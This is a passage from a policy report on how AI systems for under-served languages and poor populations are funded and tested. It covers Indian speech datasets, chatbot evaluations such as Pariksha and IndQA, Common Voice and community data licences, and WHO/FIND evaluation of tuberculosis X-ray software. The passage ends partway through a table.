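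AI4Bharat sent teams into the field to record speech. *IndicVoices* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024) reports 7,348 hours of recordings in the 22 languages from 16,237 speakers, an average of 27 minutes per speaker. The teams recorded in 145 of India's 773 districts, with an average of 112 speakers in each. Unscripted answers make up 74% of the recordings, conversations 17% and reading aloud 9%. The first two are closer to how people talk to a phone. The team used the recordings to build the first speech recogniser for all 22 languages. At the African speech projects' rates of $244 to $333 an hour, 7,348 hours would cost $1.8 million to $2.4 million, but pay and the share of transcribed speech differ between the projects.

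The laboratory did not allocate its effort by market size. *IndicVoices-R* (2024), a cleaned version of the recordings for building synthetic voices, has 172 hours of Bodo and 9 hours of Gujarati. The 2011 census counted about 1.5 million speakers of Bodo, a language of Assam, and about 55 million speakers of Gujarati, the language of one of India's richest states. The recording hours are from one release, and the gap may partly reflect where field teams finished first, but a company selling voice assistants would probably have recorded more Gujarati than Bodo.

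A smaller collection, Lahaja, tests speech recognisers on regional accents of Hindi. It has 12.5 hours of speech from 132 speakers in 83 districts, according to *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of Indian language data. At the African prices, it would have cost $3,000 to $4,200. With fewer than two speakers per district on average, it can show that a system performs poorly on regional accents in general, but not that the system fails in a particular district.

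### Asking local people to judge

A chatbot's answer to an open question has no single correct wording, so somebody who knows the language has to judge it. Companies would like to have another language model do this because it is cheap and fast. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works in ten Indian languages. The researchers came from Microsoft and Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people, many of them in villages, to collect and label language data.

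The team collected 90,000 judgments from people and 30,000 from an OpenAI GPT model, covering the answers of 30 language models. Judges either picked the better of two answers to the same question (pairwise comparison) or scored a single answer (direct assessment). Human judges and the GPT model agreed fairly well on the comparisons but less well on the direct scores, especially in Bengali and Odia. The GPT model also favoured answers from its own family of models. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B ranked highest in most of the languages, though their developers have long since replaced both.

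These results suggest that a developer could use a machine judge to decide which of two chatbot versions is better in Odia, at least if neither comes from the judge's maker. The developer would have less reason to trust the judge on whether either version is good enough to give advice. A newer judge might do better, but testing that would require new human judgments.

The people in Pariksha judged answers. In Samiksha, a later project, civil society organisations and users of health chatbots also helped decide what the test should cover and how to score the answers, according to *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025). Samiksha started with health, and its designers expected the method to work for other subjects and countries.

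Other researchers have already reused the method. For *UPDESH* (2025), a project to generate training text in 13 Indian languages, a non-profit organisation collected 4,399 questions in 11 languages on health, education, finance and law. People asked about care for the elderly, insurance, and disputes over purchases or marriage. The researchers used the questions to compare successive versions of their models in 91,982 pairings, about 21 per question, so one set of real questions can serve many rounds of development.

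Companies pay for much of this work. Microsoft's researchers led Pariksha, and Anthropic is working with Karya to evaluate chatbots on farming and law, according to Karya's *Project Vaani* page. Local people can shape such a test, but the company decides whether to run another. Researchers have also begun to test for harms specific to India. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) is an open set of six tests in 16 Indian languages, on topics including caste bias and the state's digital services. For example, it checks that a chatbot explains how to enrol for an Aadhaar number, India's digital identity, but refuses to help someone fake an Aadhaar check.

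### Google's recordings and OpenAI's questions

Google pays for Project Vaani, the largest collection of Indian speech. The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore and its technology park, ARTPARK, run the project. By March 2026 they had released 31,255 hours of recordings in 105 languages from 165 districts, according to *VAANI* (2026). That is more than four times as many hours as IndicVoices and nearly five times as many languages.

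Vaani covers so many languages because it samples places. The project aims to record 200 hours in every district, according to Kernel's *Our Languages, Our Data*. Speakers describe pictures in the language they use at home and name it themselves, so a speaker of Ahirani or Angika is recorded as such even though neither language is on the constitution's list. Nobody has to decide in advance which languages deserve data. Karya's share of the fieldwork involves more than 24,000 people in 30 districts, each speaking for 15 minutes, to produce 6,000 hours.

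Google and the institute launched Vaani in 2022, aiming to collect 150,000 hours of speech from a million people in all 773 districts and transcribe 15,000 of those hours, according to Hugging Face's *HuggingFace, IISc partner to supercharge model building on India's diverse languages*. After more than three years, they had reached only about 21% of the hours, 21% of the districts and 14% of the transcription target. The 2,043 transcribed hours average about 19 per language, enough for a ten-hour test in each if spread evenly, but large languages probably have most of them.

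Vaani also makes company and public funding harder to tell apart. Google funds it, but Telecom Live's *Under Bhashini, IISc to open source 16,000 hours of speech data* presented it as part of the government's programme. AIKosh, a government site, also lists it. The entry, *Vaani (IISc / ARTPARK)*, was last updated in August 2026 and soon afterwards showed one download and 77 views. IISc also distributes the recordings with Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models and data, so the low count probably reflects low use of AIKosh more than low interest in Vaani.

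OpenAI's IndQA follows the market more closely. *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life, and names India as ChatGPT's second-largest market. The questions are in English, Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English) and ten of the scheduled languages: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. All ten have tens of millions of speakers, but the number of speakers does not explain every choice, because OpenAI left out Urdu, which about 50 million Indians spoke at the 2011 census.

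OpenAI recruited 261 experts, including a Malayalam poet, a Telugu screenwriter and a chess grandmaster, to write the questions, the ideal answers and a list of points that a good answer should include or avoid. A language model checks each answer against the list and adds up the weighted points. This is a form of direct assessment, the method on which people and machines agreed less in Pariksha. The test includes both Bengali and Odia. The experts' list should make machine grading easier than it was in 2024, because the model no longer has to determine what a good answer contains.

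OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed. The scores are therefore low by design and could make OpenAI's models look worse than competitors' models that played no part in the selection. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores between languages, since each language has different questions.

IndQA's ten subjects include architecture, film, food, religion and sport, but not health, farming or personal finance. The people the non-profit consulted for UPDESH asked about insurance and medical care. A chatbot could greatly improve its IndQA score and still give a farm labourer in Odisha bad advice about a fever. In February 2026, companies that signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments promised more evaluation in different languages and settings.

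### Languages outside the constitution's list

In the 2011 census, about 25,000 people gave Sanskrit as their mother tongue and more than 10 million gave Bhili, which tribal communities speak in western and central India. AI4Bharat included Sanskrit in IN22 and IndicVoices but left out Bhili, because only Sanskrit is on the constitution's list.

Santali is a better comparison for Bhili. It is also a tribal language with millions of speakers, most of them poor, but parliament added it to the list in 2003, along with Bodo, Dogri and Maithili. AI4Bharat later included Santali in both of its collections, while the first public translator for Bhili came only in 2025. The listing may not be the whole cause, because Santali has its own script and a long-standing movement to promote it, which could have attracted researchers anyway. But a programme that defines its scope by the list excludes unlisted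 languages such as Bhili.

| Project | Who pays | Indian languages covered |
|---|---|---|
| Bhashini | Electronics ministry | 22 for voice, 36 for text |
| BharatGen, a state-funded language model | Indian government | 9 in August 2025, 22 planned |
| Adi Vaani, a translator for tribal languages | Tribal affairs ministry | 4 |
| Project Vaani | Google | 105 |
| IndQA | OpenAI | 10, plus English and Hinglish |

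BharatGen, which is publicly funded, also started with the biggest languages. Its first nine were Hindi, Marathi, Tamil, Malayalam, Bengali, Punjabi, Gujarati, Telugu and Kannada, according to Lokmat Times' *BharatGen AI to support all 22 scheduled Indian languages by June 2026* (2025). All nine are also in OpenAI's IndQA. But the government had promised parliament that BharatGen would cover the other 13 scheduled languages, whereas OpenAI has no such obligation.

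Some public money does reach unlisted languages through other offices. In September 2025, the Ministry of Tribal Affairs launched a trial version of Adi Vaani. The Star's *India launches AI app to save its many tribal languages* (2025) reports that it translates speech and text between Hindi or English and four tribal languages, Santali, Bhili, Mundari and Gondi. IIT Delhi led the work with three other technical institutes and the tribal research institutes of five states, according to The Indian Tribal's *Adi Vaani India's first AI powered translator for tribal languages* (2025). Storyboard18's *Tribal Affairs Ministry to launch Adi Vaani to preserve tribal languages* lists Kui and Garo as the next languages and gives the total number of tribal languages as 461. The builders presumably have test sentences. Publishing them would cost little and would let other developers check their systems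 in languages that almost no test covers.

State governments can help a language in the same way. Bhashini has built models for Mizo, Hmar and Chakma, all spoken in the north-eastern state of Mizoram, according to the Press Information Bureau's *22 Languages, Digitally Reimagined* (2025). EastMojo's *Tripura tribal languages documented under national knowledge repository* (2025) reports that central institutes have finished documenting Kokborok and other tribal languages in neighbouring Tripura. In 2013 the education ministry started a separate scheme to record languages with fewer than 10,000 speakers. Such archives hold dictionaries, stories and recordings, which are useful raw material, but developers cannot test a speech recogniser on a dictionary.

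Languages that are not on the list and lack a strong sponsor fare worse. In February 2026 a member of parliament from Assam asked what the government had done for several of the state's languages, including Bishnupriya Manipuri, which is unlisted. In its reply, the Ministry of Education named Assamese and Bengali but not Bishnupriya Manipuri.

Public funding in India tends to follow political recognition, which can come from a state government or a single ministry as well as from the constitution. Company funding follows purchasing power less consistently. IndQA does follow it, but Vaani has recorded more languages outside the constitution's list than any of the public programmes have, because Google paid researchers to sample every district instead of choosing languages. The two kinds of funding also leave different gaps. Public funding has given Bodo far more speech data than its market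 would justify, while Google's has reached Angika but has not yet produced much transcribed speech.

The government could extend testing beyond the list at modest cost. Ten hours of test speech in each of the 99 unlisted languages in the census would cost about $240,000 at the African Next Voices price, or $725,000 with three times the spending on checks. The higher figure is about 1% of Bhashini's reported budget. Finding people to transcribe and check the smallest of these languages would be harder than funding the work, particularly for those with no settled spelling. Government departments that buy language software could also require a minimum score in the local language, but they would need the test first.

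## Common Voice and the Mozilla Data Collective: data held on contributors' terms

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox web browser, asks volunteers worldwide to read sentences aloud, as Bhashini does in India. Its Common Voice project has released free speech data in nearly 300 languages. Some communities that donate recordings now want a say in who uses them. Mozilla and several other organisations have devised ways to give them one, but these controls can also keep developers from testing their systems.

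### How volunteers build a speech dataset

Volunteers choose a language on the Common Voice website and read sentences aloud. Other volunteers listen to each recording and vote for or against it. Recordings with enough votes in favour join the validated set, according to *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026), a study of the Pashto recordings. Mozilla divides some of the validated recordings into three parts, for training a system, adjusting it during development, and testing it. In Pashto, these parts hold about 20% of the validated recordings. Researchers may train on the rest, but the full validated set includes the test recordings, so researchers who download it have to remove them to avoid contamination.

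Speakers read known sentences, so nobody has to transcribe the recordings, which saves much of the labour that the African speech projects require. But people read differently from how they talk, so Mozilla also runs a smaller collection of unscripted speech. It releases both under CC0, a legal notice by which a creator gives up all copyright.

The December 2025 release of Common Voice held 38,932 hours of read speech in 289 languages, and 25,886 of those hours were validated (Mozilla Common Voice, *Release live*, 2025). The June 2026 release added 598 hours and four languages, including Khmer and Afaan Oromo (Mozilla Common Voice, *Release live*, for that version). That makes at least 39,500 hours in 293 languages, unless Mozilla withdrew some data in between. Catalan, English and Pashto make up about a quarter of the total. Catalan had 3,891 hours from 36,911 speakers in March 2026 (Mozilla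 Common Voice, *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0*, 2026). English has 3,766 hours from 99,724 speakers (Mozilla Common Voice, English datasheet), and Pashto had 2,769 hours in December 2025.

### Languages that grew with and without grants

Volunteers give their time, but the website, staff and recruitment campaigns cost money. Mozilla lists the US National Science Foundation, the chip maker NVIDIA, the Gates Foundation and the German agency GIZ as backers of its language work. In 2021 the Mozilla Foundation announced $3.4 million from the Gates Foundation, GIZ and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office for work in East Africa. That sum would buy about 13,900 hours of speech at the $244 an hour that African Next Voices cost.

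| Language | Period | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luganda (Uganda) | to 2021 | 8 | 80 |
| Tamil | to 2021 | 24 | 220 |
| Thai | to 2021 | 12 | 250 |
| Esperanto | to 2021 | 100 | 840 |
| Catalan | 2021 to March 2026 | 920 | 3,891 |
| Pashto | June 2023 to December 2025 | 1.5 | 2,769 |
| Basaa (Cameroon) | 2021 to March 2025 | new | 14 |

The East African money can't explain much of Luganda's growth, because Mozilla had only just announced that funding when it published the 80-hour figure. Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, already had 2,260 hours by then, more than twice as many as German. Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers, is the clearest case of growth from a grant. GIZ paid for a separate Dholuo collection called DhoNam, which Mozilla released in December 2025 alongside the ordinary volunteer collection.

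Esperanto is the clearest case of growth through volunteers, since no state supports it and it has hardly any market. Catalan is harder to classify because a regional government promotes the language, and public money may have helped recruit its speakers.

Pashto grew more than any other language, and accounts for about a quarter of the 10,800 hours that Common Voice gained between mid-2023 and the end of 2025. Jahani and colleagues measured how unevenly its 6,654 contributors shared the work, and found a score of 0.941 on a scale from 0 (everyone gave the same amount) to 1 (one person gave everything). A few devoted volunteers or a small paid team could produce that pattern, and the figures do not distinguish between them. People in their twenties and thirties made 79% of the recordings and people over sixty made less than 0.1%, so a test drawn from these recordings reveals little about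 how well a system understands elderly speakers.

Without a campaign or a keen group of speakers, a language's dataset can stay small for years. Basaa had 14 hours of recordings from 52 people after about four years, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for the Basaà Language* (2026). The study set aside 15% of the validated recordings, about two hours, for testing. Even widely spoken languages do not reliably attract volunteers. Arabic, with hundreds of millions of speakers, had only 157 hours in December 2025.

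### The objection to giving recordings away

CC0 gives a student in Nairobi and a multinational company the same rights, but the company has the computers, staff and capital to use them first. Its product may reach Kenyan phones before any local firm has built one, and the speakers who donated the recordings get no share of the revenue. Tarkowski (2026) makes this argument in *NOODL*, a study of an African data licence that the Mozilla Foundation commissioned and GIZ supported. Melissa Omino, one of the two lawyers who designed the licence, told Tarkowski that communities do want to share, but that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them".

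Communities often have little choice over how their data is licensed. Funders commonly require CC0 or a licence that asks only for credit, according to Creative Commons, which wrote these licences. The Lacuna Fund also required this, with exceptions for privacy and harm.

The objection is strongest for languages whose speakers have money. A company that uses donated Catalan recordings to sell a Catalan voice assistant makes a profit it could share. If speakers are too poor to attract developers, there is little profit to share, and their main problem is that no product works for them. Charging for the data could make that worse. But a small local firm might want to serve those speakers, and a free product from a large company could put it out of business. Communities also object to some uses, such as surveillance, for reasons other than money.

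### What a data trust does

A data trust is an arrangement in which a steward holds data and licenses it on terms set for the people it came from. In a complete one, a thousand speakers who record their language would go through four steps:

1. The speakers pass the rights in their recordings to a steward, who holds them on the speakers' behalf.
2. The speakers, or people they choose, decide the terms of use, and the steward has a duty to follow them.
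3. The steward checks each applicant against the terms, then grants a licence or refuses.
4. The steward collects any fees and spends them as the speakers decided, for example on payments to them or on new recordings.

A trust differs from an ordinary data seller because its steward has a duty to the people meant to benefit. In a legal trust, those people can sue a negligent or dishonest trustee. Common Voice's free releases are not a trust, because CC0 leaves no rights for a trustee to hold. Contributors decide only whether to record, anyone may use the result, and nobody is paid.

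### Te Hiku Media's guardianship licence

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio organisation in the far north of New Zealand, comes closest. Its project to teach computers Māori began with public money from New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and recorded them, then ran a public campaign. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and provided over 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Basaa volunteers gave less than a twentieth of that in four years. The difference suggests that a local organisation people trust can recruit much faster than a website can on its own.

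Te Hiku released its tools under a Kaitiakitanga licence, from the Māori word for guardianship. The licence answers the four questions as follows:

- **Ownership:** Te Hiku Media is the guardian of everything that people record in its pronunciation app, Rongo. In its transcription service, Kaituhi, whoever uploads a recording remains its guardian, under the terms that Te Hiku Media sets for that service.
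- **Decisions:** Te Hiku decides, guided by Māori custom.
- **Use:** Developers who connect to its language tools may not use them for surveillance, tracking or building Māori text and speech collections, according to Kukutai (2024).
- **Payment:** Benefits must go back to the community the data came from, according to Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*. So far they have mostly taken the form of tools, such as the app.

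Te Hiku's arrangement differs from a legal trust mainly in how tightly it binds the organisation holding the data. Te Hiku calls the licence a living document that it will change as it sees fit, so contributors rely more on Te Hiku's character than on binding rules.

Te Hiku has also turned down large technology companies that tried to buy rights to the data, according to Gazibara in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*. "And now they want to sell our language back to us as a service," said Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku, whose grandparents' generation was beaten for speaking Māori. The sums offered are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much income Te Hiku gave up. Its own speech recogniser reached 92% accuracy in Māori and 82% in speech that mixes Māori and English, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026).

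Others have followed Te Hiku's lead. In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, Taiuru (2021) proposed five more based on Te Hiku's, partly because many existing licences rely on European ideas of property. The researcher Te Taka Keegan plans to hand guardianship of a synthetic Māori voice to the three tribes of the woman who recorded it. A Wellington company donated the hosting and computing for one year, after which the guardians will need another donor or some income.

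### The Nwulite Obodo licence

Omino and Chijioke Okorie wrote the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence for African datasets. It builds on a standard open licence, under which users must credit the creators and share any adapted version on the same terms, and adds conditions that depend on the user's country. Users in developing countries, meaning any that the World Bank does not class as high-income, can use the data for free. They must keep it within developing countries, according to a summary by CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Users in high-income countries must give the provider a benefit before they use the data. The provider could ask for money, computing time, training for local researchers or a role in building the system.

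The licence lets a Kenyan company sell a product built on the data without paying, but requires an American university to negotiate. China is not on the World Bank's list of high-income countries, so Chinese AI companies also get the free terms, which Tarkowski criticises. Lelapa AI, a research laboratory, wrote a variant, the Esethu licence, that removes the Chinese exemption by treating Africa separately from the rest of the world.

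By April 2026, only the DhoNam collection used the Nwulite Obodo licence. Contributors chose it in workshops led by Lilian Wanzare at Maseno University, after learning how open licences work. This comes closer to speakers deciding for themselves than ticking a box on a website does. But the licence covers only the terms of use and payment, and a trust also needs an institution to hold and enforce the rights. Tarkowski found the benefit-sharing rules incomplete and reports no payment or other benefit under them so far. It is also unclear what speakers could do if a foreign company ignored the terms.

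Marivate notes that such arrangements take time and trust to set up, which slows data creation. The effort may be worthwhile for a large collection of training data but excessive for a ten-hour test set.

### Mozilla's marketplace

Mozilla launched the Data Collective in November 2025 as a website where dataset owners set their own terms. They can share openly, limit use to research or to certain regions, ask for something in return, or charge a price, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025). Staff review each organisation and dataset before accepting them. Since May 2026, owners can also require their approval for every download.

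An owner who charges $10,000 receives all of it, and the buyer pays the Data Collective another 5%, or $500. The Mozilla Foundation (2026) has committed up to $10 million and had spent $5 million of it by May 2026. The Data Collective would need $100 million in data sales to bring in $5 million from its 5% fee.

The Data Collective is now a British company whose founding rules commit it to giving communities control over their data. By May 2026, more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets on it. It is still not a data trust, because the licence runs directly from the owner to the user. Under Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025), the company neither licenses nor sells the data and takes no responsibility for disputes between owners and users. It can close the account of someone who breaks the terms, but a community that wants compensation has to pursue it itself.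 Owners can govern their data through a co-operative or a trust, so a community could set up its own trust and offer its data through the website.

Paid listings opened to the public on 30 July 2026. The first sellers named by Pangeanic (2026) are mostly companies, and include the language technology firms TAUS and Pangeanic as well as Karya, the Indian organisation that worked on Pariksha. Evidence of income is missing. According to the entry *Mozilla Data Collective* in a catalogue of licensing projects, there were no stable public figures for transactions in April 2026, and public sales began too recently to judge demand.

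The Data Collective's founder, EM Lewis-Jong, told Cullen (2026), in *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?*, that it had turned down paid work that would have broken its rules on paying data workers or dealing with dataset owners. Lewis-Jong did not name the clients or give the amounts. Lewis-Jong also said that some dataset owners want a commercial fee, some want to know how a company will use the data, and some want free use of the finished model.

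Common Voice moved to the Data Collective in October 2025, and developers now need an account to download it, according to the Mozilla Foundation. The recordings are still under CC0, but users may not re-host them. Because CC0 gives up the right to stop copying, the ban must rest on the contract that downloaders accept, so it probably does not bind someone who gets a copy from someone else. It should still help to keep the test recordings off the open web.

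### When the restricted data is a test

Restrictions matter more for a test set than for training data. Rivals can still buy training recordings that a company turns down, but if the company skips a test, nobody learns how well its product works. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the Babel recordings, does not let non-member companies use its data even to test a product they plan to sell (LDC, 2025). A small firm that wants to check its Igbo speech recogniser on the Babel recordings therefore has to join first.

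A fee also drives away developers who expect to gain little from a language. The Nwulite Obodo terms create the same problem without a fee, because an American developer with only a slight interest in Dholuo has to negotiate a benefit before it can use any recordings.

A trust could license the training recordings to approved users and let anyone take the test, while keeping the correct transcripts private. Mozilla has already run a competition this way. It covered unscripted speech in 26 low-resource languages, and Mozilla released training data for 21 of them, according to *Task Arithmetic with Support Languages for Low-Resource ASR* (2026). Entrants downloaded the test audio with a blank space for each transcript, as Mozilla Common Voice (2025) describes. They filled in their system's transcripts and uploaded them. A scoring program then compared these with the hidden transcripts and counted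 the mistaken words. In the main contest, a skipped language counted as 100% wrong, so entrants could not improve their average by leaving out the hardest ones.

Hiding the transcripts only partly protected this test. The audio files totaled 785 megabytes, or about 45 hours if Mozilla compressed them as it did the Basaa recordings. That is under two hours per language, which a speaker could transcribe in a few days. A company could also train on the audio alone. To prevent both, a trust would have to keep the recordings private as well, as NIST does with its photographs, and run the developers' software on its own computers.

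Other organisations have tried similar arrangements. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025), which collects speech from people with disabilities, kept its test data private in a competition to improve speech recognition. DrivenData, a company that runs such competitions, held one on children's speech. The best systems more than halved the error rate of the strongest existing model for children. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* reports that more than 828 people took part, and that the organisers planned to retrain the winning systems on more data, including sensitive recordings, and release the finished models. A Māori or Dholuo trust could also let outsiders design a system, then train it on recordings that the outsiders never receive.

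Open access alone does not make developers run a test. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a leading public ranking, covered only five European languages in its multilingual part, although Common Voice had offered free test recordings in more than a hundred languages for years. But a trust can run tests itself. Many speech recognisers are free to download, so Te Hiku could run them on its own computers and publish their Māori scores without releasing a recording or asking anyone's permission. Commercial services that run only on a company's servers are harder to test, because the trust would have to send them the recordings.

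Free testing might help a trust sell training data. A company that learns its product gets a third of Dholuo words wrong needs Dholuo recordings to fix it, and the trust has them. This is speculation, since no trust has published such a sale. At African Next Voices' price, one $10,000 training licence would pay for recording about four ten-hour tests, but not for running them. Mozilla's next competition, announced in August 2026 in Mozilla Data Collective's *New Competition Alert* (2026), is about bilingual conversation involving Spanish. Somebody will have to keep paying to test new systems in the earlier 26 languages if their scores are to stay up to date.

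## Tuberculosis X-ray software and conditions on public purchases

A purchase condition requires a product to pass a stated test before a public body or donor will buy it. It can give a company a reason to test on people it would otherwise ignore. The clearest example in AI is software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis (TB), a bacterial disease that mostly attacks the lungs. In 2021 TB was killing more than 4,000 people a day, including 700 children, according to the Stop TB Partnership (2021), an international organisation that works against the disease.

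Most people with TB are poor, but health ministries and donors buy on their behalf and look to the World Health Organization (WHO) for advice. WHO wants evidence from places like those where clinics would use the software, so independent testers collected X-rays in such places and ran the vendors' products on them. However, the buyers' own rules are less strict than this process suggests.

### Scores, thresholds and a laboratory's answers

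The software gives each digital X-ray an abnormality score, and the TB programme picks a threshold. Anyone who scores at or above it gets a laboratory test, usually of sputum (coughed-up mucus). Sensitivity is the share of people with TB whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without TB whom it clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, because the software then flags more people with TB and more people without it.

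The same score can mean different things in two vendors' products, so testers compare the products at the same sensitivity. For the review in WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, they set each product's threshold to flag 90% of the people with confirmed TB, then compared specificity. Suppose a test set has 100 people with TB and 900 without. The tester lowers the threshold until 90 of the 100 people with TB score at or above it. If 630 of the 900 without TB score below that threshold, specificity is 70%.

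This method needs a laboratory result for everyone, including people whose X-rays look healthy, because otherwise nobody would know whom the software had missed. These results require clinics, sputum samples and a laboratory, whereas a fluent speaker can write the answers for a translation test at a desk. A vendor with no business in a country is therefore unlikely to pay for TB test data there.

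### Five products in Dhaka

In the best-known comparison, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in August 2021, researchers ran five products on 23,954 X-rays that no vendor had used for training. The X-rays came from screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, run by icddr,b, a health research institute. TB REACH, a grant programme of the Stop TB Partnership, had paid for the screening, according to the Partnership's *The results are in* (2021). The products came from Delft Imaging in the Netherlands (CAD4TB), Infervision (InferRead) and JF Healthcare in China, Lunit in South Korea, and Qure.ai in India (qXR). The researchers used Xpert, a laboratory test that detects the bacteria, to determine who had TB.

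Testing everyone would have taken 23,954 laboratory tests. With any of the five software products, the centres could have used about 12,000 tests and still found more than 90% of the people with TB, or about 8,000 and still found more than 80%. Two of the products also met WHO's target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for this kind of test. This was the first independent evaluation of either Chinese product in a peer-reviewed journal.

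The Stop TB Partnership announced that the software had outperformed experienced radiologists "by far". The Partnership had some stake in that result, because its experts led the study and its purchasing service had begun to offer two of the five products, CAD4TB and InferRead, twenty days earlier. However, no vendor ran the test, and the finding held for all five products. The larger limitation is that the X-rays came from one city. The figures are also out of date, because vendors have replaced the 2021 versions.

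For *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2021) built another library of X-rays and tested 12 products on it. They noted that there were few independent evaluations, although the number of products was growing fast. The Stop TB Partnership later identified 27 developers of this software, and 11 of them answered its survey about prices, certificates and data privacy.

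### WHO's recommendation and FIND's secret X-rays

In March 2021 WHO conditionally recommended that TB programmes could use X-ray software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over (WHO, 2021). The evidence was of low certainty and came from three independent evaluations of three products, CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit's software. By January 2020 these were the only such products with a CE mark, which shows that a product conforms to European rules. WHO's panel saw the results without the brand names.

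The panel's conclusion was more cautious than the Stop TB Partnership's. The accuracy of both software and human readers varied widely between settings, and the ranges overlapped so much that WHO saw little difference between them. The panel suspected that this comparison underrated the software, because the studies had used skilled readers, while in many clinics the person reading the X-ray has no training in radiology.

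WHO also set two rules that shaped the later tests. Developers must not have access to the X-rays that testers use, a rule NIST also follows for its photographs. The recommendation covers any brand that performs no worse than the original three in outside testing, so a new brand needs somebody to run that test.

The Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics (FIND), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, built a held-out test that could do this repeatedly. *FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis* (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2024) reports almost 20,000 X-rays from countries in five WHO regions. Germany's research ministry paid for the platform through KfW, the state development bank. FIND took the X-rays from earlier research studies and cuts off developers' access to the platform during a test. Unlike the Babel teams, the developers never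 receive the test material, so FIND can test next year's software on the same X-rays.

In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit software, and FIND tested it. An advisory group reviewed the results in January 2025, and in June WHO approved six products for people aged 15 and over, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), which reproduces WHO's announcement. WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025) includes FIND's own report as an annex, which gives separate results for screening in the community and in health facilities. The advisory group had a member from FIND, so FIND had a small part in reviewing its own results, but other specialists can check the published annex.

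### What the buyers require

The Stop TB Partnership's Global Drug Facility, which buys TB medicines and equipment for national programmes, added its first two software packages in August 2021, five months after WHO's recommendation. InferRead cost $5,000 and CAD4TB $16,700, each with a permanent licence for unlimited readings. Any country could order them, regardless of who paid.

Other vendors charged per reading, usually $0.70 according to the Stop TB Partnership. A clinic that reads 100 X-rays a day for 260 days would pay $18,200 a year, so even the more expensive licence would pay for itself within the first year. A rural clinic that reads ten a day would pay $1,820 a year, and CAD4TB's licence would take about nine years to pay for itself. Either price is much lower than the prices of the portable X-ray machines in the same catalogue, $49,000 and $66,750.

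Clinics soon used the software widely. According to the Stop TB Partnership's *Artificial intelligence-powered computer-aided detection (CAD) software*, one project used it with portable X-ray machines to screen more than 430,000 people between late 2021 and autumn 2023, and found almost 14,000 (about 3%) with TB.

The Global Fund, which pays for much of the TB work in poor countries, does not require WHO's test. Its grant recipients can buy a device that meets any one of four conditions, according to the Global Fund's *Medical Devices and Core Personal Protective Equipment*. One is WHO prequalification, a formal check of a product's quality and evidence. Another is authorisation by the regulator of a founding member of the Global Harmonization Task Force (the United States, the European Union, Japan, Canada or Australia). The Global Fund's *List of eligible X-rays systems and CAD/AI software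 for TB Screening* (2025) names three software products, CAD4TB, InferRead and qXR, and all three qualified through those regulators.

The list includes InferRead, which WHO's 2021 review did not cover. Lunit's software was in the review but is not on the list, though it may still be eligible because the list is not exhaustive. However, a vendor with a European or American authorisation could sell to Global Fund recipients without passing FIND's test or any other test on patients from poor countries.

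WHO's recommendation has therefore worked mainly as advice. A ministry choosing between authorised products can prefer one that FIND has tested, and vendors who submitted software in 2024 presumably hoped for this. The timing supports this explanation but does not prove it, because a good independent result also helps a vendor sell to hospitals elsewhere.

Buyers can make the condition stricter. In December 2023 the United Nations agency UNOPS published a tender for long-term contracts to supply portable X-ray machines and this software, and it later awarded the contracts, according to UNOPS's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for the Establishment of Long-Term Agreement (LTA)* (2023). In July 2026 the Global Drug Facility invited vendors to qualify by 31 December for its next round of bids. Only vendors that meet its quality and technical requirements may bid, according to i+solutions' *Diagnostics,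 Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026). If those requirements included a minimum score on FIND's X-rays, vendors would need software that is good at reading X-rays from the countries the facility serves.

### A new threshold for each population

A programme cannot choose a threshold just from knowing that a product passed a central test. In *Using artificial intelligence to read chest radiographs for tuberculosis detection*, Qin, Sander and colleagues tested three products at several sites and found that accuracy at the same threshold differed between sites.

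Patients and X-ray machines both vary. Scars from earlier TB or a chronic lung disease can raise the software's score for someone who does not have TB now. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026), a review with a co-author from WHO, reports that HIV and old age can make TB look unusual on an X-ray, so the software may miss it.

TB software has done worse in tests in southern Africa, where HIV is common, than in the Dhaka test. *Comparative study evaluates AI products for detecting TB on chest X-rays* (Hall, 2024) describes a test of 12 products on X-rays of 774 South Africans, 258 of whom had confirmed TB. Researchers measured the probability that a product gives a higher score to a random person with TB than to a random person without it, which would be 50% for guessing. Only five products scored above 86%.

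The software's results also depend on how common TB is, even if its accuracy is the same everywhere. WHO expects fewer than 5% of people to have TB when a programme screens a whole community, and 10% to 20% when patients arrive with symptoms. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 people in each setting, assuming 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

| | Community screening | Patients with symptoms |
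|---|---|---|
| People with TB | 20 (2%) | 150 (15%) |
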